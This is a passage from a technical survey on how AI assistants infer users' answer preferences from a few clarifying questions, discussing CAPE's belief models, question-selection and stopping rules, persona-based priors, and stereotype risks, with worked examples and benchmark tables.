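After asking five questions about a task with 15 criteria, CAPE still has to predict the user's levels for the other ten. It can often predict these more accurately than the population average would, because preferences tend to be correlated. In an example from Bose and colleagues, people who want detailed explanations often also value worked examples, so a user's request for detail is evidence that they want examples too.

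Collaborative filtering uses the same kind of pattern in film ratings. But users of a film site all rate films from one catalog, while the criteria for an answer change from task to task. This makes the patterns harder to learn and leaves some doubt about how well CAPE handles a new problem.

### How one answer changes other estimates

A system that uses these patterns needs a belief model, which is a probability model of which preferences tend to occur together in people. The most direct kind would list the probability of every possible profile. With 15 criteria and six values for each (five levels and "no preference"), that list would have 6^15 entries, or about 470 billion.

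Bose and colleagues avoid this with a latent variable, z, which stands for the kind of user this is. The assistant can't observe z directly. They assume that, among users of the same kind with the same task x, preferences on different criteria are independent:

P(m | z, x) = Π_c P(v_c | c, z, x)

The left side is the probability that a user of kind z has the whole profile m. The right side multiplies, over every criterion c, the probability that such a user wants the value v_c. Preferences are still correlated across the whole population. If one kind of user tends to want both detail and examples, a user who asks for detail is more likely to be of that kind, and therefore more likely to want examples.

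When the user gives the answer v to a question about criterion a, Bayes' rule updates the belief about z:

P(z | H_new, x) ∝ P(v | a, z, x) · P(z | H_old, x)

H_old is the history before the answer, and H_new includes it. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to": the system multiplies the two probabilities for each kind of user, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To predict a preference it hasn't asked about, it averages over the kinds of user, weighted by how likely each now is:

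P(v_c = v | H_new, x) = Σ_z P(v | c, z, x) · P(z | H_new, x)

As an invented example, suppose there are only two types of user. Type A makes up 60% of the population and type B 40%.

| Chance of wanting | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| High detail | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Worked examples | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Formal notation | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Before the assistant asks any questions, the chance that a new user wants worked examples is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. The assistant then asks about detail, and the user wants a lot of it. Multiplying the initial probability of each type by the chance that such a user wants high detail gives 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for type A and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for type B. The probability of type A therefore rises from 0.60 to 0.54/0.62, or about 0.87, and the chance that the user wants worked examples rises to 0.87 × 0.8 + 0.13 × 0.3, or about 0.74. If the user had not wanted high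 detail, the probability of type A would have fallen to 0.16 and the chance of wanting worked examples to 0.38.

The forecast for formal notation stays at 0.50 whatever the user says about detail, because both types of user are equally likely to want formal notation. The assistant can learn that preference only by asking about it directly.

Suppose the model next asks about worked examples, and the user doesn't want any. Type B users are more likely to give this answer (0.7, against 0.2 for type A), so the probability of type A drops from 0.87 to 0.66. The user now fits neither type well, but that isn't a problem because the types are only used for prediction.

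The independence assumption can make the model too confident. Suppose the list also contains "thorough coverage", with the same chances as high detail, and that everyone who wants one wants the other. A user who says yes to both has given only one piece of information, so the probability of type A should stay at 0.87, but the model treats the answers as separate evidence and raises it to 0.97.

### CAPE's two belief models

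Bose and colleagues tried two belief models. One is a mixture of user types, as in the example, but with K types and probabilities learned from other users' complete profiles. With ten types and 15 criteria, it would need 750 probabilities for the preferences and nine for the types' shares, instead of 470 billion.

The other, Bayesian linear regression, did better on all four benchmarks and produced all the main results. It has no types. Each criterion has its own linear formula, which predicts the level a user wants from their answers about other criteria:

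v_c = β_c · z + ε

Here z is a list of numbers that encodes the user's answers, so it is no longer hidden. β_c is a list of weights, and ε is random error. Each of the other 14 criteria contributes two features to z. The first is 1 if the user has stated a preference on that criterion and 0 otherwise. The second is the level they want, rescaled, or 0 if it is unknown. Without the first feature, the formula might treat a missing answer as a level coded as 0.

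The model has 29 weights per criterion, one for each of the 28 features and one for a constant term. The data has about 400 distinct criteria, so the model has about 12,000 parameters, compared with 8 billion in the trained questioner.

An invented formula for the level of worked examples a user wants might be 3.2 − 0.8 × (stated a preference on detail) + 1.6 × (level of detail, rescaled to run from 0 to 1). It predicts 3.2 before the user answers any questions, 4.0 if the user wants detail at level 5, and 2.4 if the user wants detail at level 1.

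The method is Bayesian because training produces a normal distribution over the weights, with mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c, instead of a single best value for each. A prediction is therefore also a normal distribution:

mean = μ_c · z

variance = zᵀ Σ_c z + σ²

The first part of the variance comes from uncertainty about the weights, and it shrinks as the model learns from more profiles. The second, σ², covers differences between people that the formula can't explain. Only z changes for a new user while the weights stay fixed, so the system can adapt to that user without further training.

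The variance can be a poor measure of the remaining uncertainty about a user, even when the regression's best guesses change sensibly with the user's answers. Those answers should make predictions about related criteria more certain. But if the weights were known exactly, the first part of the variance would be zero, and the variance would be σ² both before the first question and after the last.

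This method also handles indifference poorly. A linear formula predicts a level for every criterion, and a normal distribution has no obvious way to represent "doesn't mind". The method can predict how formal an answer someone would want without predicting whether they care about formality at all.

### How much the correlations contribute

CAPE's average score of 80.8% is a share of the oracle gain. The ICML abstract by Bose and colleagues describes it as "80.8% alignment with ground-truth user preferences", which can be misread to mean that four out of five preferences were met.

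According to the abstract, CAPE also needs three to five times fewer interactions than reinforcement learning, but the results vary more than that across benchmarks. To reach the same alignment, CAPE needed 2.5 times fewer questions on AIME and seven times fewer on MedQA. On SocialIQA and CommonsenseQA, the ratio was more than 15, because the trained questioner scored lower after 15 questions than CAPE did after one.

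Much of this efficiency comes from the information CAPE has before it asks any questions. A method that starts near the population average is already ahead of the trained questioner on most of the benchmarks, regardless of how good the method's own questions are.

To test what the correlations contribute, Bose and colleagues removed them, so that an answer about one criterion no longer changed the estimates for others. Performance then stayed close to the population average however many questions the assistant asked. With the correlations, five questions closed 24% of the remaining gap, apparently the gap between the population average and the oracle answer. Five randomly chosen questions closed 21%, so most of the gain came from what the model inferred from the answers, and little from its choice of questions.

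It isn't obvious why the version without correlations gained so little. Writing the answers to five random questions into the average profile would correct, on average, a third of the levels that count. If wrong levels caused the whole gap, this would close about a third of it, which is more than CAPE closed. Much of the gap may have another cause. The solver that writes the oracle answer is given only the few preferences the user has, while one working from an average profile has to adjust the answer in 15 ways at once.

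The ablation also suggests that if the trained questioner had used average levels for the criteria it left blank, it would probably have matched the average but not beaten it by much. The version of CAPE without correlations does roughly this, and it ended up close to the average.

### Where the weights for a new problem come from

Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on problems that were not in its training data, but they don't explain how they obtained the regression weights for these problems. The formula for one criterion has weights for the 14 others on that problem's list, and a new problem has a different list.

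CAPE might reuse what it learned about the same criteria on other problems, but this would be difficult because the 10% filter left few repeats in the data. Bose and colleagues put the overlap between problems at 3% to 8%, depending on the benchmark. A criterion that appears in 5% of problems would be in about four of a benchmark's 80 training problems, which is enough to estimate an average. But if two such criteria occur independently, the expected number of training problems with both is 0.2, so the model would have no data on how most pairs are related.

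CAPE may instead have fitted the regression to other users with the same test problem, since each problem has 50 simulated users. That would provide plenty of data on the right pairs, but the problem would no longer be new to the model. In practice, an assistant would need complete profiles from people who had already asked it the same question.

The number of parameters doesn't settle the matter. The total of 12,000 fits only if each criterion always appears with the same 14 others. If each formula had weights for all 399 other criteria, the total would be about 320,000. If each of the 80 training problems had its own set of 15 formulas, one benchmark alone would need about 35,000.

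Which reading is right matters more to someone building such a system than the choice between types and regression. If the first is right, a developer could collect profiles once and use them for new questions. If the second is right, CAPE would suit a service that gets the same questions repeatedly, such as a tutoring program with a fixed set of exercises, but not a general assistant.

### Starting without other users' profiles

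To reduce the need for complete profiles, two studies from 2026 used a language model to supply some of the knowledge about people.

*Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026) uses a mixture with 2,058 types. Each type is a persona based on a real American who answered more than 500 survey questions for another project. GPT-5-mini uses each persona's profile to estimate how likely that persona is to give each possible answer to a new question, so nobody needs to have answered that question before. When a new user replies, the update works as in the example with types A and B, but the table has 2,058 columns.

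Wang and colleagues tested the system on an international survey of values and beliefs. For each of 17,692 people, it could ask some of 86 questions and then had to predict the answers to five others, each with four options. The system did rely on some population data, because the researchers used 70,767 other people's answers to estimate how common each persona was. They compared it with computerized adaptive testing, a family of methods from educational testing that must learn parameters for every question from people's answers to that question.

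Wang and colleagues measured accuracy by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a method gave to the person's real answer. Lower scores are better, and giving each of the four options 25% would score 1.386. After five questions, the persona method scored 1.019 and the best version of adaptive testing scored 1.044, equivalent to typical probabilities of 36.1% and 35.2% for the right answer. The difference is small, but the persona method did not learn from other people's answers to each question.

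More answers didn't always improve its predictions. It scored 0.977 with a well-chosen fixed list of 20 questions and a worse 0.998 with the answers to all 86. For simulated users drawn from the persona model itself, predictions kept improving with more questions. The predictions for real people probably got worse because some of GPT-5-mini's probabilities are wrong, so extra answers can shift belief toward the wrong personas.

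Overconfidence made this much worse. In one variant, Wang and colleagues assigned 90% probability to the answer the model considered most likely for each persona. After 20 questions chosen one at a time, this variant scored 1.399, slightly worse than giving every option 25%. A few surprising answers were enough to rule out most personas, and the system couldn't easily recover from an early mistake.

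*Agentic-Priors* deals with choices between options that have measurable attributes, such as a train and a car that differ in cost and travel time. In the standard model, each person has a coefficient for every attribute. An option's utility u is the sum of its attributes, each multiplied by its coefficient, and the probability of choosing option j is exp(u_j) divided by the sum of exp(u) over all options.

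Coefficients have no natural units, so a language model has little basis for guessing them. The prompt instead has the model estimate something easier, such as how many Swiss francs a traveler would pay to save an hour. If the model answers 30 francs and each franc of cost lowers utility by 1, then each minute of travel lowers it by 30/60 = 0.5, and a train that is 20 minutes faster is worth 10 francs more. Numbers like these become the mean of a normal prior over the coefficients, and the person's own choices then update that prior.

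The researchers tested this on seven datasets of people's choices, with 100 test users from each. Before the first choice, the method was 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than an uninformed prior, which assumed nothing about people's preferences. The largest gain slightly overstates the method's advantage because the uninformed prior did worse than chance on that dataset. The data covered trips in London with four ways to travel, and the prior was right only 21.6% of the time, while random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

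The table shows the percentage of choices predicted correctly before the user had made any, for five of the datasets. "User facts" are things like age, income or car ownership, and the last column gives the results for a model fitted to other people's choices.

| Choice | Language model, task only | Language model, with user facts | Other people's choices, with user facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday trips in London | 46.8 | 61.9 | 78.3 |
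| Intercity travel in Switzerland | 55.8 | 62.5 | 70.3 |
| Beer | 40.6 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| New cars in the US | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.1 |
| Credit cards | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.5 |

The model fitted to other people's choices did better every time. Measured by log loss, it needed data from about 6 to 40 people to match the language model's prior, depending on the dataset. Measured by accuracy, it needed at most about six people on every dataset except beer, where it needed about 65. A developer who can survey a few dozen users will therefore usually get better predictions from the survey than from the language model's prior.

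Facts about the user helped when they bore directly on the choice. For London trips, they included whether the person had a driving license, how many cars the household had and what kind of fare they paid, and accuracy rose by 15 points. For credit cards, they were only age, gender and income, and accuracy fell by 3 points. (The fall for new cars was small enough to be due to chance.)

*Agentic-Priors* also contains some of the best evidence that patterns across people help predict an individual's preferences. The language model's prior gives every coefficient the same variance and treats them as uncorrelated. When the researchers kept the prior's mean but took the variances and correlations from other people's choices, the system learned faster from a new user's choices on six of the seven datasets. Unlike CAPE's ablation, this test used data from real people. The correlations may account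 for only part of the improvement, though, because the new variances also reflect which attributes people differ on most.

### Stereotypes and unusual users

Filling in preferences from population patterns treats a person as a typical member of a group. Bose and colleagues write that someone concerned about a medicine's safety probably wants reassurance rather than clinical depth. But a pregnant pharmacist might want to know exactly how a drug reaches the fetus. If the assistant asks her about safety but not about depth, it reassures her and leaves out the pharmacology.

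In the example with types A and B, asking about detail helps more users than it harms. With no questions, the best policy is to give everyone worked examples, which is wrong for the 40% who don't want them. If the assistant asks about detail and gives examples only to people who want a lot of it, it is wrong for about 31%. About 24% of users want neither high detail nor examples, and they now get a better answer. Another 14% want examples but not high detail, and they lose their examples because most people who give the same answer don't want any.

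No amount of extra data would help this 14%, because their preferences differ from the population pattern that the model has correctly learned. Only a direct question would reveal the difference.

In CAPE's defense, its guesses start from what the user has said, not from their age, gender or job, so two people of the same age and profession who answer differently get different predictions. The obvious alternative, assuming the average preference, is also a guess about what people are like. The practical questions are whether the patterns behind the guesses are true and whether users can notice and fix a wrong guess.

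The patterns in CAPE's data may not hold for real people, because language models wrote the profiles. A belief model trained on these profiles also learns any stereotypes they contain. The test can't detect this, because the test users come from the same source. For example, if every user in the profiles who likes stories also dislikes formal definitions, CAPE would score higher for learning that pattern, even if it is false of real people.

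A mixture model also works poorly for people who resemble none of its types, because the probabilities of the types always add up to 1. Suppose two types are equally common, and a user's answers have a probability of 0.01 under the first and 0.001 under the second. The model gives the first type a probability of 91%, although the answers are very unusual for both. Wang and colleagues warn that groups missing from the set of personas will get poor predictions for this reason, and that the language model's probabilities for such groups may reflect stereotypes. All their personas are American, so the system represents a survey respondent from any other country as a mixture of American personas.

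Bose and colleagues propose that systems let users correct inferred preferences and disclose when an answer relies on inference rather than on what the user said. They tested neither safeguard, and their instructions to the solver don't support disclosure. They present the predicted profile as information "gathered from a conversation with the user" and require the solver to fit its answer to "what they actually told you", so the solver can't distinguish the user's five answers from the belief model's ten predictions.

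A simple improvement would be to give the solver two lists, one of stated preferences and one of guesses. The solver could follow the stated preferences closely and mention a guess when it affects the answer. In its reply to the pharmacist, for example, it might add that it has left out how the drug works and that she can ask for this. If she corrects the guess, the belief model can treat her correction like any other answer, which would also improve its other predictions.

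Showing the user the whole inferred profile would be more transparent, but checking 15 levels could take as much effort as answering more questions. Showing only the two or three guesses that changed the answer most would probably be better, though users would still have to recognize a wrong guess.

For persona priors, Wang and colleagues suggest checking which groups the personas represent and comparing the language model's probabilities with real answers from each group. This would catch stereotypes that individual users can't see. But it requires survey data from those groups, which a developer who relies on a language model for the prior may not have.

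## Choosing the next question and deciding when to stop

A belief model can estimate how each possible answer to a question would change its predictions, so an assistant with a rule for scoring questions can compare them before asking any. The usual rules often select different questions, but in CAPE's tests they led to almost equally good responses, and choosing questions at random did nearly as well.

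### Four rules for choosing a question

Most of the rules use entropy, which measures how uncertain something is. If P(v) is the probability of each possible answer v to a question, the entropy of the answer in bits is

H = −Σ_v P(v) · log₂ P(v)

The answer to a yes-or-no question has an entropy of 1 bit if people split evenly, 0.47 bits if 90% of them give the same answer, and 0 if they all do.

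Each rule chooses among the criteria that the assistant hasn't asked about yet, using probabilities that reflect the user's earlier answers:

- Random choice gives every remaining criterion the same chance. The belief model still learns from the replies, so this rule shows how well a system does without selecting its questions.
- Uncertainty sampling picks the criterion with the highest H(v_c), which is the one whose answer is hardest to predict.
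- Information gain about the user type picks the criterion whose answer should reveal most about z, the kind of user this is. The score is I(v_c; z) = H(z) − Σ_v P(v_c = v) · H(z | v_c = v), or the entropy of z now minus its expected entropy after the answer.
- Expected predictive information gain (EPIG) picks the criterion whose answer should reveal most about the preferences that the assistant has to predict. The score is Σ_t w_t · I(v_c; v_t), where t runs over these target preferences and w_t is the weight on each.

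In the example with types A and B, the entropy of the type is 0.97 bits before any questions. If the assistant asks about detail, 62% of users want a lot of it, which leaves 0.55 bits of entropy, and 38% don't, which leaves 0.63 bits. The expected remaining entropy is 0.58 bits, so the question gives about 0.39 bits of information about the type. The table shows the scores for all three questions.

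| Question | Entropy of the answer | Information about the type | Information about each of the three preferences, added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.96 | 0.39 | 1.05 |
| Worked examples | 0.97 | 0.19 | 1.06 |
| Formal notation | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Each rule picks a different question here. Uncertainty sampling picks formal notation because users split evenly on it, although the answer gives no information about the type or the other two preferences. Information gain about the type picks detail. The last column is the EPIG score when all three preferences, including the one the assistant asks about, are targets with a weight of 1. This score is highest for worked examples, by a narrow margin.

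Learning about the type is useful only for predicting preferences. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, make the same point about choosing training data for machine-learning models. They prove that, in one kind of model, a series of observations can give unlimited information about the model's parameters and almost none about the predictions someone wants to make. They propose EPIG to address this, and *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea to a measure that MacKay introduced in 1992. *When, Where, How* (2026) points out that, for a single target, the EPIG score is zero exactly when no possible answer would change the prediction.

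Uncertainty sampling has a better justification than the example suggests. Bose and colleagues write that it ignores correlations, and its score does consider one criterion at a time. But suppose the assistant wants to learn as much as possible about the whole profile m, and the user always answers correctly. The information in an answer is its entropy minus the entropy it would still have if the assistant knew the profile:

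I(v_c; m) = H(v_c) − H(v_c | m) = H(v_c)

The subtracted term, which is the uncertainty left in an answer once the profile is known, is zero because the profile contains the answer. The question whose answer is hardest to predict therefore reveals the most about the whole profile, regardless of how the answers are correlated. This helps explain why the rules can perform alike with simulated users, who don't make mistakes. With real people, the subtracted term isn't zero. If a question is so confusing that people say yes or no at random, its answer has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question, so uncertainty sampling would favor it even though the answer reveals nothing.

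### When the answers change the next question

A rule for choosing the next question adapts to the user only if its scores depend on the user's answers, not just on which questions the assistant has asked. A rule based on a mixture of user types meets this condition because each answer changes the probabilities of the types.

With some other models, a user's answers don't affect which question comes next. Suppose two preferences follow a joint normal distribution, each with a variance of 1, and have a correlation of 0.6. Once the assistant hears one, the variance of the other falls to 1 − 0.6², or 0.64, whether the user asked for the most detail or the least. The user's answer affects the best guess about the other preference, but the remaining uncertainty is the same for every user. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) describes the same property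 in Gaussian-process regression, a related model, and uses it to simplify the EPIG formula. In such a model, uncertainty sampling and information gain would ask every user the same questions in the same order, so a developer could write out the list in advance.

CAPE's regression avoids this because its variance for a criterion, zᵀ Σ_c z + σ², depends on the levels the user has stated, which are entries in z. Different answers therefore produce different variances. As an invented example, suppose z has three entries: a constant 1, a marker that is 1 once the user has stated a preference on detail, and the level of detail rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose also that the uncertainties about the three weights are independent, with variances of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.08, and that σ² is 0.50. The variance for the criterion is then 0.52 before the user is asked about detail. It rises to 0.55 if the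 user wants level 1 and to 0.63 if the user wants level 5.

The scores now depend on the answer, but partly for the wrong reason. Level 5 leaves more variance than level 1 only because it is coded as a larger number, and reversing the scale would reverse the effect. Both answers also increase the variance, although in a consistent probability model an answer never increases it on average. Correlations between the uncertainties about different weights in a fitted regression may prevent this increase, but the formula doesn't guarantee that. As the number of training profiles grows, the part of the variance that depends on the answers also shrinks toward zero, so the rules have almost no basis for a choice.

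Bose and colleagues illustrate adaptation with two users who ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE first asks both about conversational tone. The first user wants a lot of it, so CAPE next asks about humor and real-world examples. The second wants none, so CAPE asks about formal definitions and a structured format. CAPE finds all three of each user's preferences. The trained questioner asks both users the same five questions and finds one of the first user's preferences and none of the second's.

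To see how common this is, they measured adaptivity, which is how often two users with the same history up to a question get different next questions when they answer it differently. The table gives the percentages and includes CollabLLM, a language model trained to be a good conversation partner in general.

| Method | MedQA | AIME | SocialIQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained questioner | 17.3 | 29.1 | 28.7 | 22.4 |
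| CollabLLM | 28.3 | 44.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Trained questioner | 21.4 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 21.6 |
| CAPE | 49.2 | 39.4 | 61.8 | 43.3 |

CAPE adapts at least twice as often as the trained questioner on every benchmark. But adapting often doesn't guarantee good questions. CollabLLM adapts more often than CAPE on AIME, yet it achieves only 26% of the oracle gain there because it cycles through general topics such as the user's background.

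The measure also counts differences that have nothing to do with the user's answers. A rule that picked questions at random would score above 90%, since two users would rarely get the same one of the 11 to 14 remaining criteria. This matters for CAPE's results because the rule Bose and colleagues selected for AIME and SocialIQA has a random element. The rules they selected for MedQA and CommonsenseQA don't, so the figures for those benchmarks, 49.2% and 43.3%, are better evidence that the answers changed the questions.

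### How much the choice of question matters

Bose and colleagues compared five rules for choosing the next question, using the same belief model and five questions per user for each rule. The two "soft" rules pick questions at random but favor those with high scores. The table shows the judge's average scores for each rule.

| Rule | MedQA | AIME | SocialIQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
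| Random choice | 4.43 | 4.36 | 4.34 | 4.32 |
| Information gain | 4.44 | 4.34 | 4.34 | 4.33 |
| Information gain, soft | 4.44 | 4.36 | 4.34 | 4.31 |
| Uncertainty sampling | 4.44 | 4.33 | 4.34 | 4.32 |
| Uncertainty sampling, soft | 4.44 | 4.37 | 4.35 | 4.32 |

Choosing questions at random scores 0.01 points below the best rule on every benchmark. Scores varied by 0.01 to 0.04 points between repeated trials, so the differences are mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Across all 16 comparisons with another rule, random choice does worse in seven, equally well in six and better in three.

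Elsewhere in the same paper, Bose and colleagues say that adaptive selection saves one question per user, because it took six random questions to match five selected ones. On MedQA, the population average falls 26.8 percentage points short of the oracle answer. Five selected questions closed 24% of this gap and five random ones closed 21%, a difference of 0.8 points, or at most 0.02 on the judge's scale. Although saving a question sounds more impressive than this small gain in quality, the two results are compatible because a sixth random question adds so little. Users still benefit from answering one fewer question, but a developer who asked five random questions would lose almost nothing in quality.

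The sparse data may be part of the explanation. Each simulated user cares about only a few criteria, so a good question is mainly one about a criterion that matters to that user. CAPE's regression can't predict indifference, so none of the rules can directly target the criteria that matter. Choosing questions might help more with a belief model that represented indifference properly.

Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison using real people's answers to the survey of values and beliefs. One method picked each question that was expected to most reduce the entropy of the five target answers, given what the person had already said. Another used a fixed list, chosen on the same principle before anyone had answered. The table gives the log loss, where lower is better.

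| Questions asked | Chosen one at a time | Well-chosen fixed list | New random questions for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.019 | 1.039 | 1.033 |
| 10 | 1.006 | 1.020 | 1.022 |
| 15 | 1.001 | 0.991 | 1.015 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 1.010 |
| 30 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 1.005 |

Choosing questions one at a time worked best with a budget of five or ten. The advantage over random questions was small, equivalent to giving the right answer a typical probability of 36.1% instead of 35.6% after five questions.

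With 15 or more questions, the fixed list did better than choosing one question at a time. Wang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the belief model. Once the system favors the wrong personas, it chooses questions that would be informative about those personas, which compounds the mistake. A fixed list covers more varied topics because it doesn't react to misleading early answers. In a simulation where the belief model was correct by construction, choosing one question at a time did best for every number of questions up to 50. Adaptation therefore seems to help most when the assistant can ask only a few questions or has a very accurate model of its users.

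### Looking only one question ahead

All these rules score a question as if it were the last one, which can go wrong when two questions are useful only together. Suppose therapists who know a topic well want a short reminder, while those who are new to it want depth. But patients who have had back pain for years want depth, while those who have just hurt themselves want a short answer. All four groups are equally common.

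Asking whether the user is a therapist reveals nothing about the length they want, because half of therapists and half of patients want depth. Asking whether they know the topic also reveals nothing on its own, but the two answers together determine the length they want. The assistant could also ask whether the user generally likes long answers. The answer predicts the right length 60% of the time, which provides 0.03 bits of information.

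With a budget of two questions, an assistant that looks one question ahead first asks whether the user generally likes long answers, because only that question has a score above zero. Neither of the other two questions helps after that, so the assistant gets the length right 60% of the time. An assistant that plans both questions together gets it right every time.

The computation needed to plan ahead grows quickly with each additional question. With 15 criteria and six possible replies to each, looking two questions ahead means considering 15 × 6 × 14 = 1,260 combinations, which is easy, but looking five ahead means considering about 467 million. Wang and colleagues describe the general problem as NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of questions grows.

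Bose and colleagues expect planning to add little to CAPE, arguing that each answer already updates the predictions for all the other criteria and that the five rules perform alike. But none of those rules plans ahead, so comparing them can't show what planning would add. Bose and colleagues suggest two ways to test this. One is to search through possible future answers, which should be computationally feasible with so few criteria. The other is to keep the belief model fixed and use reinforcement learning only to choose the questions, with a reward after each one.

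### Information that doesn't improve the response

A question can be informative without helping the assistant write a better response. Suppose that, in the example with types A and B, the assistant only has to decide whether to include worked examples. Asking about detail raises the share of users for whom it decides correctly from 60% to only 69%, as before, while asking about worked examples raises it to 100%. Yet the question about detail provides more information about the user's type, 0.39 bits compared with 0.19.

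Decision theorists measure the usefulness of a question by its value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this to language models. Let b be the assistant's current belief about the user, and let U(a, m) be the value of response a to a user with profile m. The best the assistant can expect without asking anything else is

V(b) = max over a of E[ U(a, m) ]

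The value of a question q is how much its answer should improve on this:

VoI(q) = Σ_y P(y) · V(b_y) − V(b)

Here y is a possible answer to the question and b_y is the belief after hearing it. In the example, if a right decision scores one point, the question about detail has a value of 0.09, the one about worked examples 0.40, and the one about formal notation 0.

A question has value only if an answer to it could change what the assistant does. Suppose one answer would raise the probability that a user wants worked examples from 60% to 95%, and the other would lower it to 55%. The assistant would include worked examples either way, so the question has no value, even though the answer would be informative.

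*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) shows that information gain is a special case of this calculation. The two agree if the assistant's reward depends only on how much probability it gives to what the user wants. The paper compares both measures on ambiguous factual questions, using a small Llama model and a judge that scored answers from 0 to 1. Answering without asking anything scored 0.495, while choosing questions by value scored 0.553 with an average of 5.6 questions. A version that chose by information gain asked up to 9.1 questions and never scored above 0.540, because it kept asking questions that made it more certain even when they no longer improved the answer.

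These questions lacked facts, so the result may not carry over exactly to preferences about style. PrefAlign still provides a suitable reward for a rule based on value, which would choose the question expected to raise the PrefAlign score most and would favor criteria with a large weight. Bose and colleagues didn't test such a rule. Applying it exactly would require writing and scoring a response for every possible answer to every candidate question, although an estimate of the score that takes little compute might be enough.

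### Deciding when to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to ask a fixed number of questions, as in CAPE. Users know how many to expect, even if some turn out to be unnecessary.

Another approach is to stop once the assistant is certain enough, or once no remaining question would reduce its uncertainty much. Computerized adaptive tests typically stop when the standard error of their estimate falls below a threshold, commonly 0.30. Such thresholds don't account for the stakes. A level of certainty that is more than enough for choosing a tone might be far too low for choosing a medicine.

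The value of information provides a more principled rule. Dong and colleagues subtract c, which stands for the user's time and effort, from the value of each question. The assistant asks the question with the highest net value and answers once no question has a positive net value. If c is 0.10 in the example with worked examples, the assistant asks about them, which has a net value of 0.30, and then stops. It would never ask about detail, because that question's value is only 0.09, which is less than c. Weighing questions against the trouble they cause is an old idea. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces it to Horvitz's principles for interactive software.

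Dong and colleagues tested their rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. A correct guess of an animal was worth 1 point and a correct diagnosis 10, so the rule should ask more questions before a diagnosis. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty per question (c), even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives by hand. Someone still has to set c, although the researchers call the method parameter-free. The right value probably differs between users, and an assistant doesn't know how patient a new user is.

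The burden of answering questions matters a great deal when an assistant could instead rely on a good population average. On MedQA, CAPE's five questions raised the score by at most about 0.1 points over using that average, or 0.02 points per question. If the burden of answering a question outweighs that gain, an assistant that knows the average should usually ask nothing. It can make exceptions for tasks on which people are known to disagree strongly, but not for people with unusual preferences, because it can't identify them before they answer the first question.

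A rule that looks one question ahead can also stop too soon. In the example with therapists and patients, neither the question about the user's job nor the one about their knowledge of the topic has any value alone. If those were the only two questions available, a model following the rule would answer immediately, even though asking both would show it which answer to give.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues add the possibility that the user corrects a poor answer, so their system compares the value of asking with the value of answering now and receiving any corrections. With corrections allowed, the same small Llama model scored 0.57 and needed an average of 3.6 questions and corrections combined. The version based on information gain scored 0.58 but needed 6.9. The researchers also tested the method on a benchmark of household tasks in which users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk,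 and could not correct the system's plan. Given examples of other users' preferences, the system satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, about six percentage points more than an agent that always asked, and asked far fewer questions.

Correcting an answer afterward works especially well for style preferences, since a user can easily reply that the answer is too long. CAPE's tests end the conversation with the response, so they don't allow for correction and may overstate the value of asking first.

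### Eight questions instead of 131

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers a person's values from survey answers and uses them to steer a language model toward the choices that person would make. The system represents each person by 32 numbers, each with its own uncertainty. After every answer, it updates these numbers and uses EPIG to pick the question that should reveal the most about the answers it has to predict. It stops asking when the highest EPIG score among the remaining questions falls below a set fraction of the highest score at the start.

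Xu and colleagues tested this on 848 British and American respondents to the World Values Survey, which covers religion, politics, immigration and similar subjects. The system could choose from 131 questions and had to predict the answers to eight others. With one question, it achieved 43.5% of the improvement in prediction possible with a person's full set of answers, and with two it achieved 70.1%. It stopped after an average of 8.1 questions, or 6% of the questionnaire, having achieved 94% of the possible improvement. Computerized adaptive testing stopped after an average of 6.7 questions and achieved 31%, or 42% with its best threshold.

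The system was 1.65 percentage points more accurate than the best version of adaptive testing. That was about half of the improvement available, so using all 131 answers would improve accuracy by only about three percentage points.

The stopping rule also accounts for little of the reduction to 6% of the questionnaire. Xu and colleagues allowed at most ten questions, which is already less than 8% of the questionnaire, so stopping early saved only about two. Asking all ten instead of stopping early raised accuracy by 0.32 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Because the threshold is relative, the system asks at least one question even if none would help much.

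A few answers may reveal a lot about a person on this survey because many opinions vary together. The system's adjustments differed between people mainly along a range from religious and traditional views to secular ones, so an answer about religion also helps predict views on immigration and science. The results were weaker on a survey of opinions and beliefs about the world, with 33 questions to choose from. The system stopped after about a quarter of those questions and achieved 62.5% of the improvement, no clear advantage over adaptive testing. With simulated food preferences, it needed 14.7 of 20 comparisons to keep 95.6% of the improvement.

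In all these tests, the system predicted which of a few fixed options a person would choose. Xu and colleagues say they don't know which questions would be most informative for free text, or how many would be enough. Knowing that someone is religious also does little to predict whether they want a proof or a worked example. But asking about values has an advantage, because values are fairly stable. Eight answers can serve for many later conversations, whereas CAPE asks five new questions for every task.

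## Ratings, comparisons and open questions

After choosing what to ask about, an assistant has to choose the form of the question. It could ask the user with back pain to rate, from 1 to 5, how technical the answer should be. It could show a technical paragraph and a plain one and ask which is better. Or it could ask what the user hopes to get from the answer.

| Question | What the user does | What the reply reveals | How the estimate changes |
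|---|---|---|---|
| Rating a named criterion | Reads a label and picks a level | The level wanted on that criterion | The system records the level and adjusts its estimates for related criteria |
| Choosing between two answers | Reads both and picks one | Which combination of qualities the user prefers | The system changes the weight of every quality on which the two answers differ |
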